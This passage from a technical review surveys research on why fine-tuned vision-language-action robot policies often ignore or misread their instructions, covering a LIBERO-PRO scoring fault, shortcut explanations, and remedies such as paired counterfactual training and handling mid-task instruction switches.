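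Planning depends on accurate predictions, because a search for the highest predicted reward tends to pick action sequences whose reward the model overestimates. When Tirinzoni and colleagues tried MPPI, a standard planning method, on their simulated humanoid, it performed poorly on all tasks with a learned model. With the simulator itself as a perfect model, it earned 17.8% more reward than their behavioural foundation model, but took at least 30 minutes to plan and carry out 300 steps, or ten seconds of movement. TD3, retrained for each reward, still earned about 40% more than this planner, so the search missed better action sequences even with perfect predictions.

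## New instructions and rearranged scenes

A VLA takes written instructions, so a user can ask for a new task without retraining it. This only helps if the network chooses its movements using both the instruction and the current scene. In several tests, fine-tuned VLAs repeated a movement from their training data when the instruction or the position of the objects required a different one.

### Missing objects and nonsense instructions

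One LIBERO task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. Zhou and colleagues altered this task in several ways while developing LIBERO-PRO. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. With the bottle back in place, replacing the instruction with random letters made almost no difference.

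OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when the target object was moved more than about 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some successes up to about 0.4. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined both tasks. It replayed fragments of familiar movements without assembling them into a sequence.

The benchmark applies such changes to all four suites. Two of the changes are counterfactual. One swaps the objects' positions but keeps the original instruction, and the other changes the target or action named in the instruction. With objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

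### A fault in the LIBERO-PRO scores

Some of the published LIBERO-PRO scores are wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) describes a fault in the released code, which the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged. For reworded instructions and new tasks, the benchmark writes the altered instruction into a task file, but the evaluation program took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. The policy therefore received the old instruction. On new tasks, the success test checked the new task, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have scored close to zero.

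Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and retested the official π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 models, with 500 trials for each figure. Success rates in per cent were:

| Model and test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unchanged | 98.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| π0.5, reworded | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| π0.5, new object appearance | 98.0 | 94.4 | 88.8 | 66.8 |
| π0.5, positions swapped | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 |
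| π0.5, new task | 53.0 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 17.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, positions swapped | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, new task | 51.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The Object suite's new tasks are feasible despite the low scores on them. A scripted program that read the target's name from the instruction and was given the exact object positions succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

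The correction matters when comparing models across papers. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a remedy discussed below, lists new-task scores for π0.5 of 1%, 1%, 0% and 1% on the four suites, against 53%, 11%, 21% and 17% after the correction. For swapped positions, which the fault did not affect, the scores in *APT* are 20%, 17%, 38% and 8%, close to those of Chen and colleagues except on Spatial. One would expect this pattern if the new-task scores in *APT* came from the faulty program.

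Older scores for reworded instructions are also uninformative, because the policy never received the new wording, though the corrected scores are high too. The nonsense test may be uninformative for the same reason if it ran through the same code. The finding that the policy fails with swapped positions is still valid, and even the corrected new-task scores are at least 42 points below those on unchanged tasks.

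### Tests that remove or replace the instruction

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on the suite of long tasks. The lack of a significant drop on the Goal suite is surprising, because its ten tasks all start from the same scene, which should not be enough to identify the task without an instruction.

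They then named a different target from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success test to match. The success rate fell almost to zero. In most of the recorded examples, the robot still went for the original target. When told to pick up the butter, for example, it took the alphabet soup. This explains why rewording the instruction, as described in the section on camera and lighting changes, lowered the LIBERO models' success rates so little.

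Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further in *LangForce* and trained a policy without any instructions. The policy combined a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an action module like GR00T's. They compared it with the same model trained with instructions, using RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

| Benchmark | Trained with instructions (%) | Trained without (%) |
|---|---|---|
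| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

On Goal, the policy without instructions did about as well as picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other benchmarks, it could infer the task from the objects in view. The experiment shows how little these benchmarks require language, but not that a normally trained policy ignores it. The normal policy could not reach its 97.4% on Goal without using the instruction.

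Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on two large real-robot datasets. The final training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they consider comparable, although 0.13 is over 60% higher. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated versions of real-robot tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded in almost no trials, while the normal policy scored 55.2%. The normal policy therefore can't have been relying on the image alone, although Lian and colleagues take the other policy's failure as the key evidence for a visual shortcut.

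Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They tested a π0.5 model, fine-tuned on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, on putting a named fruit on a plate. When they replaced the fruit's name with that of another fruit on the table, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. They then kept the original instruction but swapped the positions of the two objects, and the robot grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 trials. They note that 3 is a lower bound on how often it reached for the correct fruit, since the measure doesn't separate reaching for the wrong object from failing to grasp the right one. These are small samples from a single task, but the altered words did reach the policy, so the LIBERO-PRO fault doesn't affect these results.

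### When the scene already reveals the task

One explanation for these results begins with how people record demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, and a recording pairs hundreds of different images with a single instruction. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out how this affects the training objective.

Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. If nearly every image in the dataset occurs with only one instruction, the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, $H(\ell\mid v)$, is at most some small number $\epsilon$. The information that the instruction adds about the action can't be larger than that:

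$$I(a;\ell\mid v) = H(\ell\mid v) - H(\ell\mid v,a) \;\le\; H(\ell\mid v) \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The same quantity equals $H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell)$, which is the difference between the lowest possible training loss without the instruction and the lowest with it. Calling these losses $\mathcal{L}_{V}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{VL}$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{VL} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{V} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{VL} + \epsilon.$$

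Suppose 99 of every 100 images occur with only one instruction, and the other occurs with two equally likely instructions. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.01 bits, and learning to use language perfectly can reduce a network's average loss by at most that amount. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, as in the Goal suite, the limit is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

The bound shows that using the instruction can lower the loss only slightly on such data. It doesn't show that the network will ignore the instruction, because a policy that uses it also reaches a low loss. Xu and colleagues argue that training favours the vision-only policy because it is simpler. This is plausible and fits the camera-view shortcuts that Xing and colleagues found in pooled datasets, but it is a claim about how networks learn, which the bound doesn't cover.

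### Instructions that select a familiar movement

Chen and colleagues propose instead that the policy does use the instruction, but only to pick one of the movements it has learned. They ran the official π0.5 model on 381 altered LIBERO tasks. A person then watched each recording and compared the robot's behaviour with the original task, the requested one and the other demonstrated tasks.

| Suite | Trials | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture of the two | Requested task, at least roughly | No coherent movement |
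|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%. Some of the alterations were so mild that the old behaviour could still be right. Excluding those leaves 291 trials, of which 87% showed familiar behaviour. A second person labelled 117 of the recordings and, in 91% of them, agreed with the original label on whether the behaviour was familiar. Results for GR00T N1.7 were similar, with 73% familiar behaviour and 13% incoherent movement.

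The Goal trials are the hardest to explain if the policy ignores language. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot carried out another task from its training set in 21 of 30 trials. The scene was the same, so the new words must have made the robot switch tasks, but it switched to the wrong one.

The Object trials show that these policies still use camera input during the movement. When the researchers swapped the target with another object, the robot usually took the object now in the target's old position. When they moved the target by just 10 centimetres, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 trials. In nine further trials, they swapped the objects and then shifted the one in the target's old position. The robot followed the wrong object to its new position every time, so it was neither replaying fixed coordinates nor looking for the object named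 in the instruction.

Chen and colleagues call this failure *instruction-action binding*. The instruction selects a familiar kind of movement, and visual feedback then adjusts it.

### Replacing the policy's internal state

If this account is right, something inside the network should correspond to the selected task. In π0.5, the vision-language part turns the images and the instruction into stored numbers, which the action module uses to produce a movement. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal trials in which the robot had carried out another demonstrated task. For each trial, they computed the numbers that each of the ten training instructions would have produced in the same scene, and ranked the instructions by how similar these numbers were to those from the trial. The instruction for the task the robot carried out came first in 34 of the 45 trials, compared with 22 when the instructions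 were ranked by similarity of wording alone.

They then ran whole trials on the Object suite, replacing the stored numbers at every step with a set computed from a different task's first image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 trials with the original numbers. An equivalent replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 trials.

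No redirected robot completed either the other task or its own. The substituted numbers also came from a fixed image, so the action module lost its up-to-date view of the scene, and the old image rather than the instruction may have caused some of the redirection. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the instruction by keeping the current image and substituting only the instruction, though they examined only a single predicted action chunk. The change in the chunk matched the demonstrated movement of the substituted task better than those of other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18.

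### Where the two explanations conflict

Under both explanations, the failure comes from demonstrations in which one cue is enough to determine the movement. Swapping objects can't distinguish between the explanations, because a familiar scene and a familiar instruction would each trigger the old reach.

Changing the instruction but not the scene can test whether a policy relies on vision alone, since such a policy would behave as it did before. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed unchanged behaviour in all ten of their trials. Chen and colleagues changed the destination in Spatial instructions, and the robot kept to the original placement in all 30 trials. But reliance on vision alone can't explain the results on the Goal suite, where π0.5 does the right task in 96% of ordinary trials and often switches to another task when the words change.

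The training data may explain the difference. On Spatial, Object and Long, the scene and the instruction each identify the task, so a network can fit the demonstrations with either. On Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions succeeded on the first three suites and failed on Goal. A fine-tuned VLA may therefore ignore the words in one suite and use them as a task label in another, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every model and dataset.

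The binding account also has a weakness, because it can explain either outcome. If the robot sticks to the original task, the new instruction was still closest to the old one, and if it switches, the new instruction was closer to a different instruction. A proper test would measure closeness first and then use it to predict the robot's behaviour. The ranking experiment measured closeness, but only in trials that Chen and colleagues had selected because the robot had switched.

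A policy that doesn't act on its instruction may still encode it internally. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear readout on the activations of their VLABench model to estimate how much of a task remained. The first version gave almost the same estimate whether or not the instruction named the right fruit. The second, which was trained on examples with the wrong name and read from a middle layer, reliably indicated no progress when the name was wrong, but was much less accurate at tracking progress overall. The information was therefore available midway through the network, though this doesn't show whether the action module used it.

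The disagreement affects which training data to collect. If policies ignore words, the obvious remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the policy needs the instruction to know which task to do. Lian and colleagues recommend this for future datasets. If policies use words as labels for fixed movements, the data also need to pair the same instruction with scenes that require different movements.

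### Two policies with the same training loss

A small example shows why the second kind of data matters. Every demonstration of "pick up the bowl" has the bowl on the left and a cup on the right. A *grounded* policy finds the object that the instruction refers to, $r(\ell)$, in the current scene $s$ and acts on the result:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a\mid g(s, r(\ell))\big).$$

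A *lookup* policy finds the training instruction $\ell_j$ that is most similar to the current one and performs the movement that went with it:

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big).$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a list of numbers and $d$ measures the distance between two such lists.

| Policy | Training scene (bowl left, cup right) | Training loss | New scene (cup left, bowl right) |
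|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Reaches left | 0 | Reaches right and takes the bowl |
| Lookup | Reaches left | 0 | Reaches left and takes the cup |

Both policies give the demonstrated movement a probability of 1, so the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is zero for both. It would still be zero for both after a thousand more demonstrations with the bowl on the left.

If the training set also includes an equal number of demonstrations with the bowl on the right, the lookup policy receives the same instruction in both scenes and has to give the same answer. Its loss is lowest when it assigns each movement a probability of one half, which gives $-\ln\tfrac12\approx 0.69$. The grounded policy still has a loss of zero, so training now favours it.

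### Paired demonstrations

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, which they call equivariant counterfactual training. For LIBERO it works as follows:

1. A program mirrors the scene of an existing demonstration, or shifts objects in it, and leaves the instruction unchanged.
2. It transforms the recorded path of the gripper in the same way.
3. A controller makes the robot follow the new path in the new scene, and the program keeps the recording only if the robot completes the task.
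4. Each training update includes a demonstration together with its altered partner.

Unlike Fei and colleagues' replay of old actions, this can produce examples that need different ones.

The main comparison used π0.5 with its language model frozen, and each figure is an average of three training runs. Success rates in per cent with swapped positions were:

| Training data | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
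|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 |
| Altered scenes added, sampled independently | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 |
| Altered scenes added, trained in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 |

The altered scenes account for about 20 of the 23 points, and pairing adds the rest. The test layouts were not in the training set. Even between the most similar test and added layouts, object positions differed by an average of 6.4 centimetres. Performance on new tasks improved less, from 21% to 28% on average, and did not improve on Spatial.

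More of the same demonstrations had no such effect. Using all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them barely changed success with swapped positions on three suites and lowered it on Object. Reinforcement learning on the original tasks changed the ordinary model's scores for swaps and new tasks by less than four points. During this training, the RL agent could practise new movements, but only in scenes where the lookup policy already earns the reward.

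Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR5e arm that had to put a named object in a box. Each model learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard model's demonstrations all came from one layout, while the other two models' demonstrations were spread over that layout and three mirrored versions of it. With the objects and box in positions that none of the layouts contained, the standard model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the model with varied layouts in 30, and the model that also trained on pairs in 35. In the familiar layout, the scores were 40, 37 and 37 out of 40. The improvement in new positions could be described simply as the benefit of showing the robot more positions, which in this set-up also means showing it more reaches for the same instruction.

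Some datasets already contain demonstrations suitable for pairing. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the drawer, slider and switch are in different places in each training scene. Pairing existing demonstrations of the same instruction raised the rate at which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

Paired training teaches only the distinctions that the added data contain. After it, the share of the 381 altered tasks in which π0.5 roughly followed the request rose from 27% to 48%, though the two models also differed in which parts of the network the researchers had fine-tuned. When Spatial instructions named a new destination, the robot completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When they named a new object, the robot still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names the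 same black bowl, so the policy could learn those tasks without using the object's name.

### Why front-to-back mirroring failed

In an early version of the method, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene in the Object suite from front to back, which reverses part of the required movement. This cut the policy's success rate on the unaltered tasks from 94% to 24%.

They attribute this to what the camera records. Mirroring a scene front to back leaves the most prominent objects in similar regions of the image, so the two scenes look much alike even though they need different movements. In the bowl example, this corresponds to a network that can't tell whether the bowl is on the left or the right. Both movements then fit the same input, so the grounded policy also has a loss of 0.69. The added data rule out the lookup policy but don't make a better one learnable.

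A policy that chose one of the two movements at random and stuck to it would succeed about half the time. The observed success rate of 24% is lower, perhaps because the policy chooses again with each action chunk and can change direction partway through.

Mirroring from left to right moves the objects to the other side of the image, and success on ordinary tasks stayed at 93%. Adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror brought success on those tasks to 97%. But in these trial runs, which used only the Object suite, success with swapped positions stayed below 8% for every construction that Chen and colleagues kept. The large gain on Object appeared only when they trained on all four suites together. This kind of data therefore needs scenes that look different, but such scenes were not enough on their own.

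### Changing the objective or the order of training

Other remedies work with existing datasets. LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, changes the training objective. It processes each example twice, once with the action module limited to information from the image and once with the instruction as well. It then rewards the network for a high value of

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)},$$

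which is zero for a policy that ignores the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(\ell\mid a,v)/p(\ell\mid v)$, so it is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. The method raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, of which 2.3 points came from a change to the network's architecture. On a real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials.

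The two papers by Xu, Zhu and colleagues change the order of training. Both split the policy into two factors,

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi^p(a\mid v)\,L(\ell\mid v,a).$$

The first factor gives the movements that are plausible in the scene, and the second gives how well each movement fits the instruction. BayesVLA, the 2025 method, first trains a policy on images and actions alone. It then freezes this policy and trains extra layers that receive the instruction. The reasoning is that once the vision-only policy has learned what it can from the image, any further reduction in the loss has to come from the instruction.

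APT applies the same training order to large VLAs. An action module normally starts with random weights, and Xu and colleagues argue that this leads it to learn visual shortcuts and damage the language model it is connected to. They therefore pretrain the module without language, then add layers for the instruction and train the whole network.

On LIBERO-PRO, they report an average of 27% over swapped positions and new tasks for APT, 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. They conclude that LangForce's approach improves performance on new tasks but worsens it when objects are moved. The correction to the benchmark undermines much of this comparison. With Chen and colleagues' scores, π0.5 averages 26%, almost the same as APT, and outperforms LangForce on new tasks in every suite. The fault doesn't affect LangForce's low scores with swapped positions, between 2% and 11%, but the models also differ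 in architecture and pretraining.

A separate test gives better evidence for APT. In a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with random layouts and camera positions, Xu and colleagues trained the same network with and without the first stage, which pretrains the action module. Pretraining raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers, and from 34% to 58% with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

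## Instructions changed while the robot is acting

In most of the tests described so far, the robot received its instruction before it moved, but people also change their minds partway through a task. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a LIBERO-trained π0.5. The robot was told to put the alphabet soup in a basket and then, while the arm was reaching, to fetch the salad dressing instead. When the new instruction came at control step 8, the robot followed it in 7 of 10 trials. When it came at step 16, the robot followed it once and put the soup in the basket seven times, although the dressing was in plain view.

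### Two identical bowls

The main experiment uses two LIBERO tasks that share a starting scene. One black bowl stands on the stove and an identical one on a wooden cabinet. The instructions differ only in which bowl should go on the plate, so at the start nothing but the words identifies the task. A trial runs as follows:

1. The policy begins under one instruction and computes new actions every five control steps.
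2. At a chosen step, the program replaces the instruction with the other one and leaves the robot and the objects where they are.
3. The trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the new task before the old one, within 220 steps.

Li and colleagues switched the instruction in both directions from 20 starting arrangements. They fixed the policy's random numbers so trials from the same arrangement were essentially identical until the switch. The table shows how many of the 40 switches each model followed.

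| Step of the switch | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 40 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 39 | 18 | 2 |

Together, the two models followed all 80 instruction switches made at the start, 2 of 80 made at step 15, and 1 of 1,040 made between steps 20 and 80. The gripper typically closed on the bowl between steps 37 and 51, so at step 15 it was still empty and the arm could have changed direction. Both models almost always completed either task when the instruction stayed the same.

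When the robot failed, it completed the old task or froze, meaning that it stalled or turned too late to finish either task. For switches between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% of trials and froze in 26.9%. π0 did each about half the time.

### A new object or a new destination

Whether a policy follows a new instruction depends heavily on what the instruction changes. On LIBERO's Goal suite, π0.5 followed every switch issued at the start. When the switch was to a different object, it followed only 12 of 48 issued at step 20 and 1 of 48 issued at step 60. When the new instruction kept the same bowl and changed where to put it, the policy followed every switch up to step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. Its success fell sharply only at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl toward the old destination.

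*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in 13 VLA configurations, including OpenVLA and others with different designs from π0. Average success was 95.8% on the original object tasks and 1.6% when the instruction named a new object partway through. When it named a new destination instead, success ranged from 36% to 69% across configurations. The object and destination tests used different scenes, but the gap also appeared within a single scene, where π0 and π0.5 each completed all ten changes of destination but none of five changes of object made once the gripper held the first one.

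Even the rare successes often came late. DM0.5, the best of the 13 at switching to a different object, finished the old task first in 96% of the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted as successes. Those cases would be failures under the stricter rule used in the two-bowl experiment.

### When the arm's position makes the instruction redundant

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations, each of which has one instruction throughout. The arm starts in the same position for both bowl tasks, so a policy needs the instruction to choose a direction. A few steps later, the arm is on its way to the stove, and every training example with the arm there has the instruction to fetch the stove bowl. The images and the arm's motion are then enough to predict the next demonstrated action.

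They call the set of such states the *committed region*. Write $\chi$ for a state, made up of the images, the joint readings and the recent motion. The state belongs to the region if the demonstrations pair it with only one instruction, $g(\chi)$. Now take any policy $\pi$ and build a second policy that ignores the instruction inside the region:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid\chi,\ell)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid\chi,g(\chi)) & \text{inside the region}\\ \pi(a\mid\chi,\ell) & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

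The two policies have the same training loss because the loss is an average over recorded examples and the policies agree on all of them. Outside the region, the policies are identical. Inside it, the recorded instruction $\ell$ is always $g(\chi)$, so replacing one with the other does not change the policy's output. The policies differ only when a user gives a second instruction inside the region, which never happens in the data.

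More demonstrations of the same kind don't break the tie, as with the grounded and lookup policies in the previous section. Recording several tasks in each scene, a remedy from that section, doesn't break it either. The Goal suite already does this, so the policy has to use the instruction at the start, but it doesn't have to use it later.

A policy that uses the instruction gets a lower loss than one that ignores it only if the training data includes examples of the same state with different instructions and different actions. A policy that ignores the instruction then has to divide its probability between those actions, which raises its loss.

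Like the bound in the previous section, the proof doesn't show that training will produce a policy that ignores the instruction. Li and colleagues also rely on networks' tendency to use simple cues. They assume a sharp boundary around the region, whereas in real data the instruction becomes redundant gradually.

Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the task from the policy's image features, computed with an empty instruction. At the start, the two bowl tasks looked identical. By step 10, when most instruction switches were already failing, the classifier identified the task correctly 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5.

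That match in timing is only a correlation, but Jiang and colleagues changed the arm's posture directly. They interrupted π0.5 and DM0.5 partway through a task and continued either from the arm's current posture or from a neutral one, with the objects in the same places. From the current posture, both models first touched the nearer object in all 40 trials, whichever object the instruction named. From the neutral posture, DM0.5 first touched the requested object in all 40 trials, and π0.5 did so in 29.

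Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave much the same explanation several months earlier in *ReSteer*. They measured how much the instruction affected a policy's action in a given state. Across several models and training sets, this measure correlated at 0.74 with success after the instruction changed.

### Attention persists while the effect fades

A VLA's action module uses attention weights to combine information from the images and the words. One might expect the weight on the instruction to fall as the policy stops following it. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the attention with the instruction's actual effect on movement. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the predicted movement when the new instruction replaces the old one in the same state, and let $d^*$ be the change needed to head for the new target. The share of the needed change that the policy makes is

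$$\rho=\frac{\Delta\cdot d^*}{\lVert d^*\rVert^2}.$$

If the movement has to shift 10 centimetres to the left and the new words shift it by 4, then $\rho=0.4$.

For π0.5, $\rho$ fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20. Over the same period, attention to the instruction stayed between 92% and 120% of its initial level. In one run, "cabinet" still received more attention than any other word in the new instruction at step 30, yet all 16 movements sampled from the policy led to the bowl on the stove.

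The effect did not vanish in π0, where $\rho$ was 0.41 at step 20 and stayed above a third through the grasp. Switches failed there too, so a partial correction is evidently not enough to pull the arm away from the old target. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction's effect on movement fell by a factor of 10 to 100 before contact in π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5. *DeRail* (2026) found that, in π0.5, differences between instructions persisted throughout the language model but became much weaker in the action module.

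### Amplifying the new instruction

If attention is already high, raising it further should achieve little. Li and colleagues tried this on π0.5 and got at most 5.0% of switches between steps 12 and 42 to succeed, compared with 1.2% without help. A second method computes the model's output under both instructions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde v = v_{\text{new}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}).$$

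This reached 11.2%. It succeeded in 8 or 9 of 20 trials at step 12 but in at most 1 of 20 at any later step. When the two outputs are the same, their difference is zero, so no weight $w$ can help.

*DeRail* shows that contrasting instructions can work much better in other settings. Its method looks for tasks whose demonstrated paths pass close to the gripper and steers away from the actions the policy would take under those tasks' instructions. In the CALVIN simulator, with the instruction switched between steps 15 and 21, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, with a switch at step 20, the gain was smaller, from 52.2% to 62.2%. Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a simpler contrast on the same suite. How much a contrast can recover therefore depends on how much difference between the instructions remains at the switch.

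### Moving the arm to change the task

If the arm's state determines which task the policy performs, moving the arm can change the task. One way to do this is to open the gripper, return the arm to its initial pose and restart the policy with the new instruction. This works in the bowl scene because the initial state doesn't identify the task, so the policy uses the instruction again.

Li and colleagues instead move the arm forward, to a state typical of the new task:

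1. A program collects arm poses from successful runs of the new task, taken at least ten steps before the gripper closes.
2. It selects a target pose that balances the time needed to get there against the time the new task would still take.
3. A simple controller opens the gripper, lifts the arm, carries it across and lowers it to within 2 centimetres of the target.
4. The unmodified policy takes over under the new instruction.

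At the target pose, even a policy that ignores the instruction should carry out the new task, because that state appears in the demonstrations only with that task. The table shows the percentage of instruction switches between steps 12 and 42 that succeeded.

| Remedy | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| More attention to the new instruction | – | 5.0 |
| Contrast with the old instruction | – | 11.2 |
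| Retreat and restart | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| Move to a state typical of the new task | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Fine-tuning on switching data | 62.5 | 85–89 |

The difference between the two ways of moving the arm is statistically significant for π0 but not for π0.5. Moving forward is smoother, as the commanded action jumps only about a fifth as much at the switch. On the Goal suite, however, retreating did better at step 20 (for π0.5, 97.9% against 70.8%). Retreating also needs no recordings of the new task, while the forward method stores absolute positions and would have to be adapted if the objects moved far.

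The choice of target matters mainly because the target has to be a pose from before the grasp. When the program could also select poses from after the grasp, the robot froze in 98.8% of trials, because the arm was where it would normally be carrying a bowl but the gripper was empty. Li and colleagues select the target with optimal transport, a method for finding the best match between two sets of points, but a weighted average of the candidate poses gave almost the same target. Across all the methods they tried on π0.5, the success rate was 87.7% when the policy took over within 3 centimetres of a typical approach to the new bowl and 3.4% when it took over more than 15 centimetres away.

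Both methods drop whatever the gripper holds, which is acceptable in LIBERO but may not be in a kitchen. On LIBERO's Object suite, Jiang and colleagues found that releasing the object and retreating raised π0.5's success after a grasp from 1 to 19 of 50 trials, but an object fell in 49 of the 50. The lower success may be related to the suite itself, where policies can often ignore the instruction from the start.

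### Training on switches

To test the explanation based on data, Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on runs that contain switches. A script interrupted the policy, used the other bowl's exact position from the simulator to move the arm 15 centimetres above it, and let the original policy finish. As with DAgger, the policy learned to respond in states that its own behaviour had produced. This gave 477 successful runs with a switch, to which they added 119 without one. Ordinary imitation learning on these runs raised success on committed switches from 1.2% to 87.5%, with no helper program at test time. The same network could therefore learn to follow late instructions once the data made them useful.

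They also built a version in which the instruction could influence the actions only through one added token, trained to attend to the named object. With further changes to the training data, it reached 92.1% on π0.5. On π0 it did worse than ordinary imitation, so the design doesn't yet transfer between models.

ReSteer generated its switching data by joining the path of one task to the path of another at a similar stage. On a real arm, π0.5 fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations completed 90% of single tasks but only 33% of switches between tasks. With the switching data added, it completed 85% of single tasks and 73% of switches. In simulation the gain was only about ten points.

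### SwitchVLA and tests on real robots

All the experiments by Li and colleagues took place in simulation, with two closely related models, and the most detailed ones used a single pair of tasks. Independent evidence comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, a different team that had studied the problem more than a year earlier. It tested policies on the Goal suite with switches before the robot touched an object, during contact and after the action. Success rates in per cent were:

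| Policy | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |

SwitchVLA creates its switching examples from ordinary demonstrations. During training, it sometimes pairs a recorded image with the instruction for a different task and changes the target action to match. If the robot is touching an object, the target is the recorded motion in reverse, which moves the object back. Otherwise, the target is a direct movement to the new task's usual starting pose. The network also receives the previous instruction and an estimate of whether the gripper is in contact. Because the same state appears with different instructions and different actions, a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer match the training loss of one that follows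 it.

On two real robot workstations, π0 failed every trial in which the instruction changed during contact, while SwitchVLA succeeded in 95.1% and 96.5% of them. The comparison somewhat favours SwitchVLA, because a trial counted as a success only if the robot also dealt with the old task the way SwitchVLA is designed to. A policy that dropped the first object and then completed the new task would have been counted as failing. Reversing a motion also can't undo some actions, such as pouring out a drink.

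Wang and colleagues ran a real-robot test that doesn't depend on this rule. They fine-tuned π0.5 on four tasks for an xArm, and it completed each in 80% to 100% of trials when the instruction stayed the same. When only the instruction changed, it completed the new task in 43% of trials if the arm was midway to the first object and in 14% if it was about to grasp. Their remedy adjusts the network's internal activations so that the policy itself moves the arm to a pose typical of the new task. This raised the rates to 100% and 94%. Each combination of tasks and timing had only five trials, and results without the remedy varied sharply between task pairs. Midway through reaching for a button, the robot switched to putting a bowl on a shelf in all five trials, but it never switched from the shelf task to the button.

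## How far broader training data help

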